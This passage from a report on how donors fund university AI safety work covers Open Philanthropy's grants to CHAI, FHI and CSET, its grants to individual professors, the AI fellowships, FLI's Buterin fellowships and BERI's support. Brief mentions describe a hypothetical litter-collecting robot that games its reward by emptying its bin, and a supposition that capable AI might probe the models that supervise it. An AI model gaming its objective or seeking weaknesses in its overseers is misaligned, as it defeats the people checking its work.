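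Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI that total $20,439,235, but it files only the $1,995,425 from 2017 under AI. It files the large 2018 package under global catastrophic risks, although part of it paid for AI work. Counting only the grants filed under AI would therefore capture about a tenth of the money, while counting every grant to FHI would also include funding for pandemic research. Neither method shows how much FHI spent on AI safety, and FHI left much of its largest grant unspent.

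### The Georgetown centre

The largest centre grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a grant of $55 million over five years, recommended in January 2019. This was almost ten times CHAI's launch grant. CSET advises policymakers on new technologies and their effect on national security, and initially focused on AI.

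Open Philanthropy expected governments to make more decisions about AI as the technology advanced, and wanted them to have good advice. It believed national security officials often cared too much about staying technologically ahead of rivals and too little about accidents and arms races. A centre with its own security experts might persuade these officials where computer scientists could not.

The money let CSET hire a team from outside the university. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Other founding members came from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and Open Philanthropy itself. CSET cost much more than CHAI partly because professors who already had university posts did much of CHAI's work.

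Open Philanthropy named several ways the grant could fail. The centre might be unable to give useful advice while the risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood, and it might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. The funder also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge. In August, after Dewey Murdick had replaced him, it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET thus kept its main donor through a change of leader, a situation FHI never faced. CSET had also grown quickly, and by then it reported more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports. Murdick credited the funding model, which let researchers choose important topics without having to meet the deadlines of short projects.

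The published figures for the August increase differ. CSET put it at $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's own entry, and neither explained the difference. Both versions bring Open Philanthropy's support above $100 million. These are its main grants to the three centres:

| Centre | Date | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
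| CHAI | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10 million |
| CHAI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million |
| FHI | 2017 | $1,995,425 | Not stated | Not applicable |
| FHI | 2018 | $12,250,810 | 3 years | $4.08 million |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | $11.00 million |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | Not applicable |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | $12.97 million |

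CSET's three grants total $101.92 million. This is 73% of all the money Open Philanthropy recommended directly to the three centres, including the smaller FHI grants that the table omits, and more than eleven times what FLI awarded in its 2015 and 2018 competitions combined. A total for university AI safety that includes CSET therefore mostly reflects the budget of one think tank.

Open Philanthropy files all three CSET grants under risks from advanced AI, so sorting by focus area would count all of CSET. It would also leave out most of FHI. Much of CSET's work is not closely related to AI safety in the usual sense. CSET (2026) describes a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contracts, research on biotechnology, and a tool that shows where workers with computer security skills are in demand. CSET also held a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, which is much closer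 to the concerns of CHAI. Separating the funding for the two kinds of work would require CSET's internal budget, so the practical choice is to report university totals with and without CSET.

CSET's other donors have given much less. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has given it $5 million over five years for research on AI and computer security, about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's total. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, notes that CSET relies on organisations outside the university for funding. Georgetown houses CSET and lends it its name, but apparently doesn't give it a budget that could support 50 people if the main donor withdrew.

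The big grants ran until 2025. That September, Helen Toner, a founding member who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced Murdick, becoming interim executive director, as reported in CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. The centre used the change to review its strategy. According to CSET, it was still operating in 2026 and planned to do more on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. It is not clear how much of its money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

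## Project grants to individual professors

A project grant pays one professor's group to work on a stated line of research for a few years. It is usually cheaper than a centre grant and easier to end, since the professor still has a university post and other research when the grant runs out. It also differs from a fellowship in that the professor, not the donor, chooses the students.

Most of FLI's competition awards were small project grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy began making larger ones to professors of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Its staff talked to researchers it thought highly of, asked what they would like to work on and recommended grants for some of them, without holding a competition.

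### How Percy Liang got his grant

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of FLI's 2015 grant winners. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 so that he could spend time helping it decide whether to make a much larger grant, according to its *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. Applicants usually do this work unpaid, which may have driven some strong researchers out of FLI's competition.

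Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a grant of $1,337,600 over four years, one of several planned for "top AI researchers". The funder intended these grants to bring younger researchers into the subject, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a research field. Two technical advisers reviewed Liang's description of the problems he wanted to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress on them. They disagreed with him and with each other about the value of some parts, but both recommended the grant.

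Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work, with about three graduate students. The funding was roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year, more than five times what many of FLI's 2015 projects had available.

Liang chose from four topics: protecting AI models against deliberate attacks, checking that the software behind a model does what its designers intended, getting models to recognise when they are likely to be wrong, and giving a system its goals through a conversation in ordinary language. He thought he could make measurable progress on these topics, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy accepted that their effect on catastrophic risks would be much harder to evaluate. Since those risks were its main interest, four years of good papers could leave it unsure whether the grant had served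 its purpose.

### The other recipients

These are the grants to Liang and the other recipients of the first wave, including the batch of early 2021:

| Recipient | University | Date | Amount | Years | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | March 2017 | $25,000 | Not stated | Planning |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 | Reliable machine learning |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | Montréal | July 2017 | $1,600,000 | 4 | AI safety, with topics left open |
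| Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup | McGill | July 2017 | $800,000 | 4 | Bengio's safety agenda |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 | Robots with badly specified goals |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | Not stated | $100,000 | Not stated | Security of machine learning |
| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | UC Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | 3 | Robust and interpretable models |
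| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 | Robustness and learning values |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | Early 2021 | $1,430,000 | 3 | Adversarial robustness |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | Early 2021 | $590,000 | 3 | Robustness |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | Early 2021 | $330,000 | 3 | Adversarial robustness |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | Early 2021 | $300,000 | 3 | Adversarial robustness |
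| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | January 2021 | $265,000 | 3 | Adversarial robustness |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Not stated | $330,000 | 3 | Adversarial robustness |

The grants total $10.81 million, slightly less than the Georgetown centre's launch grant provided in an average year. Berkeley researchers received $4.04 million of this, or 37%, in addition to the money that went to CHAI.

The Montreal grant is hard to classify because Open Philanthropy names the institute now called Mila as the recipient, but in 2017 described it as a research group based at the Université de Montréal. That description makes the grant a better candidate for the direct count than SFF's $4 million in 2024. Without the Montreal grant, the total is $8.41 million.

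Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) calls Mila "already fairly well-funded". But Bengio said he could make good use of another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy recommended that amount. Pineau and Precup estimated they could use $200,000 a year between them and also received the full amount.

Open Philanthropy chose Bengio mainly because of his students. It understood that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. If some of them became interested in safety there, they could take that interest with them. Bengio also shared many of the funder's views on AI safety and seemed likely to encourage the rest of his laboratory to work on it.

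Levine and Dragan's project was closer to the central worry about advanced AI. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, they start by noting that engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective to optimise. If the engineers specify the objective carelessly, a system that pursues it well can still behave badly. For example, a robot rewarded for each piece of litter it collects might empty its bin and start again. The two professors planned to study such failures in robots with four graduate students, and each professor would give about a fifth of their time. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes their funding as two gifts. Universities often charge less overhead on a gift than on a grant, so more of the money may have reached the research.

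Abbeel and Tamar worked with generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. They wanted to use these models to make other AI systems more robust and easier to understand. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* adds that the money would pay for doctoral students and summer undergraduates. The last grant before 2021 went to Steinhardt. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, his students were to study robustness, how a system can learn what people value, and how to combine the preferences of different people.

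### How much freedom the professors had

Open Philanthropy let the professors change their plans. Levine and Dragan could adjust their focus during the grant, and Open Philanthropy wanted Bengio's students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with other safety researchers. It thought Bengio's grant would be worthwhile even if he did only what he first proposed, although its advisers had reservations about parts of that proposal.

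Open Philanthropy preferred to keep Liang's options open and work through its disagreements with him over several years. It gave two reasons: AI safety was a new field in which good researchers could reasonably disagree about what was promising, and its own judgement might be wrong. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who handled several of the grants, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful.

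This much freedom also lets a professor keep doing the same research under a new name. FLI relied on annual reviews to prevent this in its 2018 call, while Open Philanthropy relied more on conversation. It planned to discuss results with Liang about every six months, with shorter talks perhaps once a month, and to speak to Bengio after six months and then once a year.

Open Philanthropy judged these grants mainly when deciding whether to renew them. It expected to stop funding Bengio if he spent half or more of the money on directions it didn't find promising. For Liang, it would consider its advisers' opinion of his work, his plans and whether his students were entering the field. Waiting until renewal gave the professors several years of security, but a grant could go wrong for a long time before the funder did much about it.

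### Why a safety funder paid for adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. A model is adversarially robust if it still gives the right answers when an attacker chooses its inputs.

Open Philanthropy gave its clearest explanation of why this matters for safety when it recommended $100,000 for Boneh, a Stanford professor, and Tramèr, his doctoral student. Most tests measure a model's average performance, while security researchers look for its worst. Open Philanthropy thought such research was a promising way to ensure that models were "doing the right thing" in general, not only in the cases their designers had tried. It also hoped that more money for the subject would move the wider field in a useful direction, and called the gift "a small nudge". Under a separate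 $2,351 contract, Open Philanthropy paid technology costs for Steinhardt and three others studying attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen.

By early 2021 the grants had become much larger. Madry, Song, Brendel, Hein and Xie together received $2.9 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, almost half of it for Madry. Open Philanthropy explained each grant in a single sentence, as support for research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", so its reasons have to be inferred mostly from its earlier grants.

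Many of the grants were also much smaller than those of 2017. Liang's grant came to about $111,000 a year for each of his students. At that rate, the $110,000 a year that Open Philanthropy recommended for Song would pay for roughly one student, as would the grants to Kolter and Hein, while Madry's could support about four. Brendel and Xie received theirs as early-career researchers. A modest grant probably matters more to them than to an established professor, because they have had less time to find other funding.

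A good objection to spending so much on adversarial robustness is that a model that resists attempts to make it fail at its task may have been given the wrong task. Levine and Dragan's litter robot, for example, could be perfectly robust and still empty its bin. Adversarial robustness was also an established topic in machine learning, so the worry that many researchers would have done the work anyway applies here, as it does to some of FLI's 2015 awards. The case for the grants is stronger if one thinks that very capable AI systems will face clever attackers, or will search for weaknesses in the models that people use to supervise them. In either situation, average performance would be a poor guide to safety.

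Open Philanthropy kept funding adversarial robustness research after that batch. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021) records a recommendation by Open Philanthropy of $320,000 for Robin Jia in August 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* records $330,792 for Santurkar in the same month, and Open Philanthropy lists the same amount for Dimitris Tsipras, also at Stanford. The largest of these related grants, which Open Philanthropy again described as early-career research, was $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. The following year, Open Philanthropy put much more of its university money into open calls.

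### Three donors and a new group at Cambridge

Several donors shared the cost of David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. Krueger had worked on AI safety before the university appointed him, and in 2021 he needed money for doctoral students and computers.

The Long-Term Future Fund agreed to provide up to $200,000. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the application, explained why in the fund's *May 2021* (2021). He thought CHAI was the only university group with enough people working on technical safety. Students interested in the subject often had to join labs that studied something else. Gleave estimated that training in a safety group would save a student the six months to a year that others would spend after graduating on reading the literature and working out their views.

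He also hoped the group would attract people from outside effective altruism, which had influenced a large share of the field's researchers. Attracting them was potentially the largest benefit and one of the least certain.

Gleave did not want to fund every new safety group. He thought most of the best academic AI research happened at about 20 universities, and that groups elsewhere would attract weaker doctoral applicants and have less influence. He counted Cambridge among them, though he would have been more excited about a group at Stanford or MIT.

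Krueger needed computing hardware and funding for students, and both needs were easy to check. The laboratory he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student, and a student there confirmed that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time. Many scholarships in Britain exclude international students, and Krueger received his job offer after many of that year's deadlines had passed. With his own funding, he could make offers to students before other universities took them.

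The grant was unrestricted, so Krueger could spend it on a student whom the fund would have rejected. Gleave accepted this risk because Krueger had strong reasons to choose good students and was probably at least as able to judge them as the fund was. Gleave also thought that experienced supervisors might soon become less scarce, which would make Krueger's group less important. Even so, he judged that the group's short-term benefits alone were just enough to justify the grant.

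The Long-Term Future Fund expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to support Krueger as well, and the two agreed to share the cost. If SFF gave him money, the first $120,000 would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF evaluators then recommended the $1 million from Tallinn, which appears to have met this condition. Open Philanthropy added support in April 2021, which it puts at $250,000 over four years.

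The three published figures add up to $1.45 million, but if SFF's $1 million includes the $120,000, Krueger's group received $1.33 million. Either way, about two-thirds of the money came from Tallinn.

Some money for work with Krueger went to individuals instead of the university. Open Philanthropy recommended £5,000 for Usman Anwar to do research with him, and one of his doctoral students, Lauro Langosco, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* also lists Krueger among the recipients of a 2022 open call. Counting only the three 2021 grants therefore understates the group's total funding.

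Krueger later moved to the Université de Montréal. A grant usually stays with the university that received it unless the university and the donor agree to transfer it. The donors' entries for the Cambridge grants record no transfer, so it isn't clear how much money, if any, moved with him. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant was due to last until about 2025, and some of it may have been unspent when he left. SFF lists no later grant under his name. Donors who fund a new group because of one professor risk that professor leaving, and the university can't easily find another supervisor for the group, even if it keeps the computers.

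### What came of the grants

Open Philanthropy's later funding decisions give some idea of what it thought of the work. Liang's 2021 renewal gave him about 50% more per year than his earlier grant. His research had presumably passed the test the funder set in 2017, but Open Philanthropy described only its hopes for the new grant and reported no results from the old one. Liang later led a $2,937,000 project, funded through an open call, to test AI systems' computer security skills.

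Dragan's laboratory received $775,000 in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025). Her first grant should have ended in about 2021, so the 2025 grant is weaker evidence about the original project. Xie received another $114,000, enough to cover two graduate students' salaries and other costs.

Open Philanthropy's conclusions about Montreal are less clear. It recommended $237,931 for research at Mila on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral concern, a different subject with its own rationale. It also lists $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila. That is $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year under the 2017 grant, but Open Philanthropy does not describe it as a renewal.

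Some of the younger researchers became professors. Tramèr was an assistant professor by November 2023. Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support* records $25,000 that month for him and a doctoral student to run a competition in detecting Trojans, which are hidden faults that someone has planted in a model. Aditi Raghunathan received $87,829 for postdoctoral research at Berkeley in 2021. She later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy recommended $343,235 for her work on adversarial examples. Both now train students, as the funder had hoped.

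*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), a paper from Brendel's group, suggests what a safety donor might gain from robustness research. Researchers often claim to have found a defence against adversarial examples, but their own attacks may be too weak to test it. The paper describes a check in which the researcher alters the model so that a correct attack must succeed. If the attack fails, it was too weak to show that the original defence worked. The original tests of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check. The paper appeared during Brendel's three-year grant, but the grant may not have paid for it.

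### What might have happened without them

Most of these professors would have continued their careers without Open Philanthropy, so the effect of the grants depends on how much additional safety research they produced. At least four of the 11 people named in the grants up to 2019 already had some connection with AI safety. Liang had won an FLI award, Abbeel and Dragan belonged to CHAI, and Steinhardt had advised the funder. For them, the grants probably expanded existing work more than they changed its direction.

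Bengio may have become interested in AI safety before Mila received the grant. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion from the time of the grant, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been fairly dismissive of AI safety three years earlier and credited an FLI conference with changing his mind. Another reported that Krueger, then one of Bengio's students, ran safety meetings at Mila and had helped to interest him in the subject. These are only forum comments, but if they are right, Krueger's interest in safety came before the Mila grant and helped bring it about.

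It is similarly hard to tell whether grants changed the careers of other students. Open Philanthropy chose Tramèr partly because he was already doing excellent work on machine learning security, so he might well have become a professor in the subject anyway. Gleave was sceptical even about paying for a doctorate directly. He thought most talented students could find other funding, and that his fund's grants had usually helped people start a doctorate sooner without altering their long-term careers.

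There is a stronger case that Krueger's group needed the money. Cambridge had already hired him, so he would have had a laboratory without the grants, but it would have started with too few computers and with students who had missed most of the usual scholarships. The grants probably made the group larger in its first years. Comparing it with other new Cambridge groups from the same period, which had to rely on the usual funding sources, would give a better idea of how much larger.

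## Fellowships for doctoral students and early-career researchers

A fellowship pays for a named person's study or research. The university usually handles the money, since it charges the tuition and often pays the student's stipend, an allowance for living costs. If the student leaves, the professor normally can't spend the rest on someone else, whereas a project grant would allow that.

Many doctoral students in machine learning are paid from their supervisor's grants, so they tend to work on whatever those grants fund. Such a student can study AI safety only if the supervisor has money for it. A fellowship removes that requirement, and the student then needs only a professor willing to supervise the subject. Fellows still rely on that professor for advice and usually for computers, so they are only partly independent.

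A fellowship also benefits the student's professor. If the professor would have paid the student to do the same research anyway, the fellowship mainly frees that money for other work, which may be unrelated to safety.

### Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) describes funding of about $1,245,000 over five years for seven doctoral students. The funder chose them from more than 180 applicants, looking for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. It also wanted the fellows to form a community and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

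Students on the Open Phil AI Fellowship could work on any topic in AI. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees every year through the fifth year of the doctorate. A new doctoral student would therefore receive $250,000 over five years, plus tuition and fees.

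The fellowship became much harder to win: one applicant in 26 succeeded in 2018, compared with about one in 80 in 2021. It had more than 175 applicants for eight places in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019) and more than 380 for ten in 2020 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, 2020).

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount | Where they studied |
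|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | $1,245,000 | Oxford (2), Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, MIT, Stanford |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | $2,325,000 | Berkeley (3), MIT (2), Stanford (2), Oxford |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | $2,300,000 | Stanford (4), Berkeley (2), Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Oxford, Toronto |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 | Berkeley (2), Stanford (2), MIT |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1,840,000 | Berkeley (4), Cambridge (2), ETH Zurich (2), Stanford (2), EPFL in Lausanne |

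Grants for the five classes of the Open Phil AI Fellowship total $8.71 million, about half of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly. All the amounts are estimates, because tuition and exchange rates change. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for the first class, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's later figure.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists $1,000,000 for four fellows but profiles five people. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists $1,300,000 for five. Neither funder explains the $300,000 difference, but it is roughly the cost of one fellow, so one of the five may have turned the fellowship down or left early.

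Average funding per fellow ranged from about $167,000 in 2022 to $291,000 in 2019. Students already partway through a doctorate had fewer years left to fund, which explains some of the difference. Adam Gleave, for example, joined the 2022 class in his fifth year at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy also shared the cost of five fellows that year with FLI.

### How much of it was safety research

Some of the early fellows worked on subjects far from AI safety. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had built the first AI system to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez at Oxford was looking for ways to build much larger neural networks, and Stanislav Fort's work at Stanford included applying machine learning to X-ray astronomy. Other fellows did research closer to the donor's concerns. Smitha Milli at Berkeley studied how a system could learn what people want when they don't act rationally,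 and Dan Hendrycks, also at Berkeley, was building tests of how well a model's behaviour fits human values.

Open Philanthropy left the fellows to work out which research would be most valuable. It was betting on able people early in their careers, who might move toward safety later or influence colleagues. The worry about relabelled research is a little different here than with FLI's competitions, because many fellows never claimed that their current project was about safety. But this approach also makes the programme very hard to evaluate, because a fellow who did excellent work on something else for five years could count either as a failure or as someone who might still move to safety.

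None of the seven fellows' profiles from 2018 mentions alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, but six of the eleven fellows in 2022 described their work in those terms. FLI shared the costs of four of those six, so its narrower rules may partly explain the change, along with growing interest among students.

### The end of the programme

Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, announced the fellowship's last call for applications, due at the end of October. The fellowship offered up to five years of support, with a chance of renewal, and students who already had funding could apply. Open Philanthropy announced the resulting class in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no later class, and the funder doesn't seem to have published a reason for stopping.

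Coefficient Giving still funds doctorates through its career development and transition funding. Its example of a suitable applicant is an undergraduate who wants to do a master's or doctorate in machine learning to help reduce the risks of advanced AI. The same programme supports people doing unpaid internships, postdoctoral positions, online courses and independent study. This support is broader and less visible than a fellowship, with no annual class of fellows. The funder now leaves most individuals' names off its grant pages, so it is hard to tell whether it supports more or fewer doctoral students than it did in 2022.

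### The Buterin fellowships

FLI named its fellowships after Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift had made it rich, and runs them with another non-profit, the Beneficial AI Foundation. Its doctoral fellowship offers nearly the same terms as Open Philanthropy's did: tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* gives $40,000 as the maximum stipend. FLI also refunds shortlisted students' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes, so students can apply for the fellowship and to universities at the same time.

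The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has much stricter eligibility rules. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page limits the awards to research on existential safety, meaning how AI could cause human extinction or another permanent catastrophe, and how to prevent it. Research on preventing self-driving car crashes or making AI systems more capable doesn't automatically qualify, so Gomez's work on larger networks would probably have needed a different justification. Students who have already started a doctorate must also show that they would otherwise lack funding for this research, which makes it less likely that FLI is paying for work a professor would have funded anyway.

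| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein (Berkeley); Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin (ETH Zurich); Usman Anwar (Cambridge); Stephen Casper (MIT) | Nisan Stiennon (Berkeley) |
| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon); Kayo Yin (Berkeley) | Peter Park (MIT) |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey (Stanford); Angira Sharma (Oxford) | Nandi Schoots (Oxford); Ekdeep Singh Lubana (university not given) |
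| 2025 | Samyak Jain (Berkeley); Jared Moore (Stanford) | None listed |
| 2026 | Yawen Duan and Lisa Thiergart (Oxford); Joie Zhang (Washington) | None listed |

The two funders each paid half for five of the fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022): Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Treutlein and Jin, who also belonged to the Max Planck Institute in Germany. Adding the two programmes' lists together would count all five twice.

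The Future of Life Institute's list of fellows has also changed. An earlier version of its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page listed Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023. He may have moved, deferred the award or won a second one.

The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship pays $80,000 a year plus $10,000 for research costs, and the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page names only four recipients. University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* gives a maximum term of three years and directs applicants to the university's sponsored programs office. According to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*, a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, must promise support in writing.

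After the first year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed only two or three new doctoral fellows a year. FLI will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, according to its *Fellowships* page, which gives no date for a decision. The pause also covers its separate fellowships for doctoral students who study US-China AI governance. With Open Philanthropy's programme gone, a student starting a safety doctorate in 2027 has fewer dedicated fellowships to apply for than one who started in 2022.

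### Grants to individual students

The Long-Term Future Fund gives students smaller and more varied grants, often to solve a particular problem. Its report *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant of up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, to spend three years on a doctorate at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning. He planned to study how far the development of human intelligence is a good guide to the development of AGI, a comparison behind many people's expectations of advanced AI.

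He had applied to Cambridge after the usual funding deadline, so without the grant he would have had to wait a year for university money. He was still applying for funding elsewhere and agreed to return part of the grant if he succeeded. Asya Bergal, who assessed the application, thought highly of his earlier writing on the risks of AGI and preferred that he do philosophy full-time instead of engineering.

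The fund also gave up to $40,000 to an anonymous doctoral student whose university pay was too low to cover a new laptop. The fund managers thought the lack of money was slowing the student's research and raising the risk of burnout. Because donors couldn't check an anonymous grant, the fund asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review it. He thought the grant was clearly good enough, though he worried a little that the student might leave AI safety after graduating.

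Mrinank Sharma, a doctoral student at Oxford, received $9,798 to live on while he took a break to study the effects of lifting COVID-19 restrictions. Bergal didn't expect the research to matter much for the long-term future. She supported it because it could build the reputation of someone who intended to work on AI safety, a reason a government science agency would be unlikely to give.

These three grants totaled almost $200,000, about 40% of what the fund awarded that month. The share in later years is harder to work out because the fund made public reports optional in 2021.

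### Where fellows studied and where they went

Open Philanthropy's and FLI's lists contain 53 doctoral students, counting anyone on both lists once. Sixteen studied at Berkeley and 13 at Stanford, together 55% of the total. Seven studied at Oxford, five at MIT, three each at Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich, two at Cambridge, and one each at four other universities.

At least 12 of Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows had an adviser already funded through one of the FLI or Open Philanthropy grants to professors and centres. Steinhardt advised three of them, and Liang, Dragan, Krueger and Tenenbaum two each. These students probably had less need of a fellowship to study safety than students elsewhere. But their supervisors knew the subject, and the extra money may have let those supervisors take on more people.

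The fellows' later careers are difficult to trace, since Open Philanthropy's profiles describe fellows at the time it chose them and FLI gives a new post for only one, Jin, who is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Chris Maddison, from the first class in 2018, was supervising a member of the 2020 class at Toronto by that year. Aditi Raghunathan, also from the first class, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. These three professors are weak evidence about the rest of the 53 fellows, because people who stay at universities are easier to find in grant records than people who join companies.

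FLI's fellows must now confirm that they know its view that joining a company racing to build AGI without pushing for strong regulation does more harm than good, even on the company's safety team. Anyone who takes such a job within two years of completing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including stock, to a charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among these companies. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had chosen Maddison while he was also a research scientist at DeepMind.

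FLI wants to keep safety researchers free of financial ties to these companies. But the rule may put off good students who think they could do useful safety work there, and a student who accepts it has to decide about five years ahead.

### A fellow who leaves early

Ngo gave up his doctorate in 2021 after a year and went to OpenAI to work on AI governance, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for three years of study. If it had spread the full $150,000 evenly over those years, about $100,000 would have been left when he quit. Ngo had agreed with the fund to return money if he found another source of funding, but the fund's report doesn't cover what would happen if he quit, and there is no public record of a repayment. A total of support for Cambridge students could therefore count this grant at three times what Ngo used.

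For Cambridge, the grant mostly failed, since the university lost the student and any research he would have done there. The fund wanted to help a person do useful work on AI risk, and it had compared the doctorate with more engineering at DeepMind, not with governance research at OpenAI. By that standard, the year may have been worth paying for. Ngo later resigned from OpenAI as well. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that he had found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

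FLI's current rule wouldn't clearly cover a case like his. Its two-year period starts when a fellow completes the fellowship, and someone who leaves for OpenAI after one year hasn't completed it.

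## Support paid to an outside charity on a group's behalf

A grant for a centre, a project or a student usually ends up in a university account, and the group has to follow the university's rules to spend it. Those rules can delay even a group with plenty of money. FHI's small grant that took 308 emails is an extreme case, but donors have thought the problem serious enough to fund an outside charity that hires people and buys things for the group.

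BERI has provided this kind of support since 2017. Its founder, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has also worked at CHAI, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000 for the new charity and received $14,838, according to the fund's *March 2017* (2017). The fund noted that a charity independent of any university could help several groups and work faster than a university.

### How a collaboration works

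Requests to BERI can be quite small. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), BERI's director, writing as sawyer, mentions hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying for monthly software subscriptions and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support. He also hoped that removing such obstacles would improve researchers' morale.

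A collaboration with BERI begins with an application. In its calls since 2022, BERI has invited both research groups and individual academics to apply, and it has accepted some as "trial collaborators". It checks that applicants' work fits its mission, which centres on reducing existential risk. Collaborators can then ask for help as needs arise.

If a professor needs a software engineer for three months, the professor tells BERI what the job involves, and BERI hires and pays the engineer. The engineer works with the professor's students much as a university employee would, but has a contract with BERI. If the group needs equipment, BERI orders it and pays the supplier. The university never receives the money, so it can't take overhead from it, though donors have to pay for BERI's own staff.

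The group gets this help free. Some donors give BERI money for a particular group, and others support BERI's general work, which lets it help groups that have no donor of their own.

### How fiscal sponsorship differs

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains that the sponsor also holds the money, provides contracts, files returns and makes sure the spending serves a charitable purpose. The sponsor doesn't normally fund the work. For example, BHL, a biodiversity library with a fiscal sponsor, still has to raise its own money.

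The day-to-day work of sponsoring a project can look much like what BERI does for a professor. But the professor's group belongs to a university that could have received the grant itself, so BERI gives the group a second way to spend money, whereas a sponsored project has to use its sponsor or set up its own charity. BERI now does both kinds of work, so not every payment to BERI is linked to a university.

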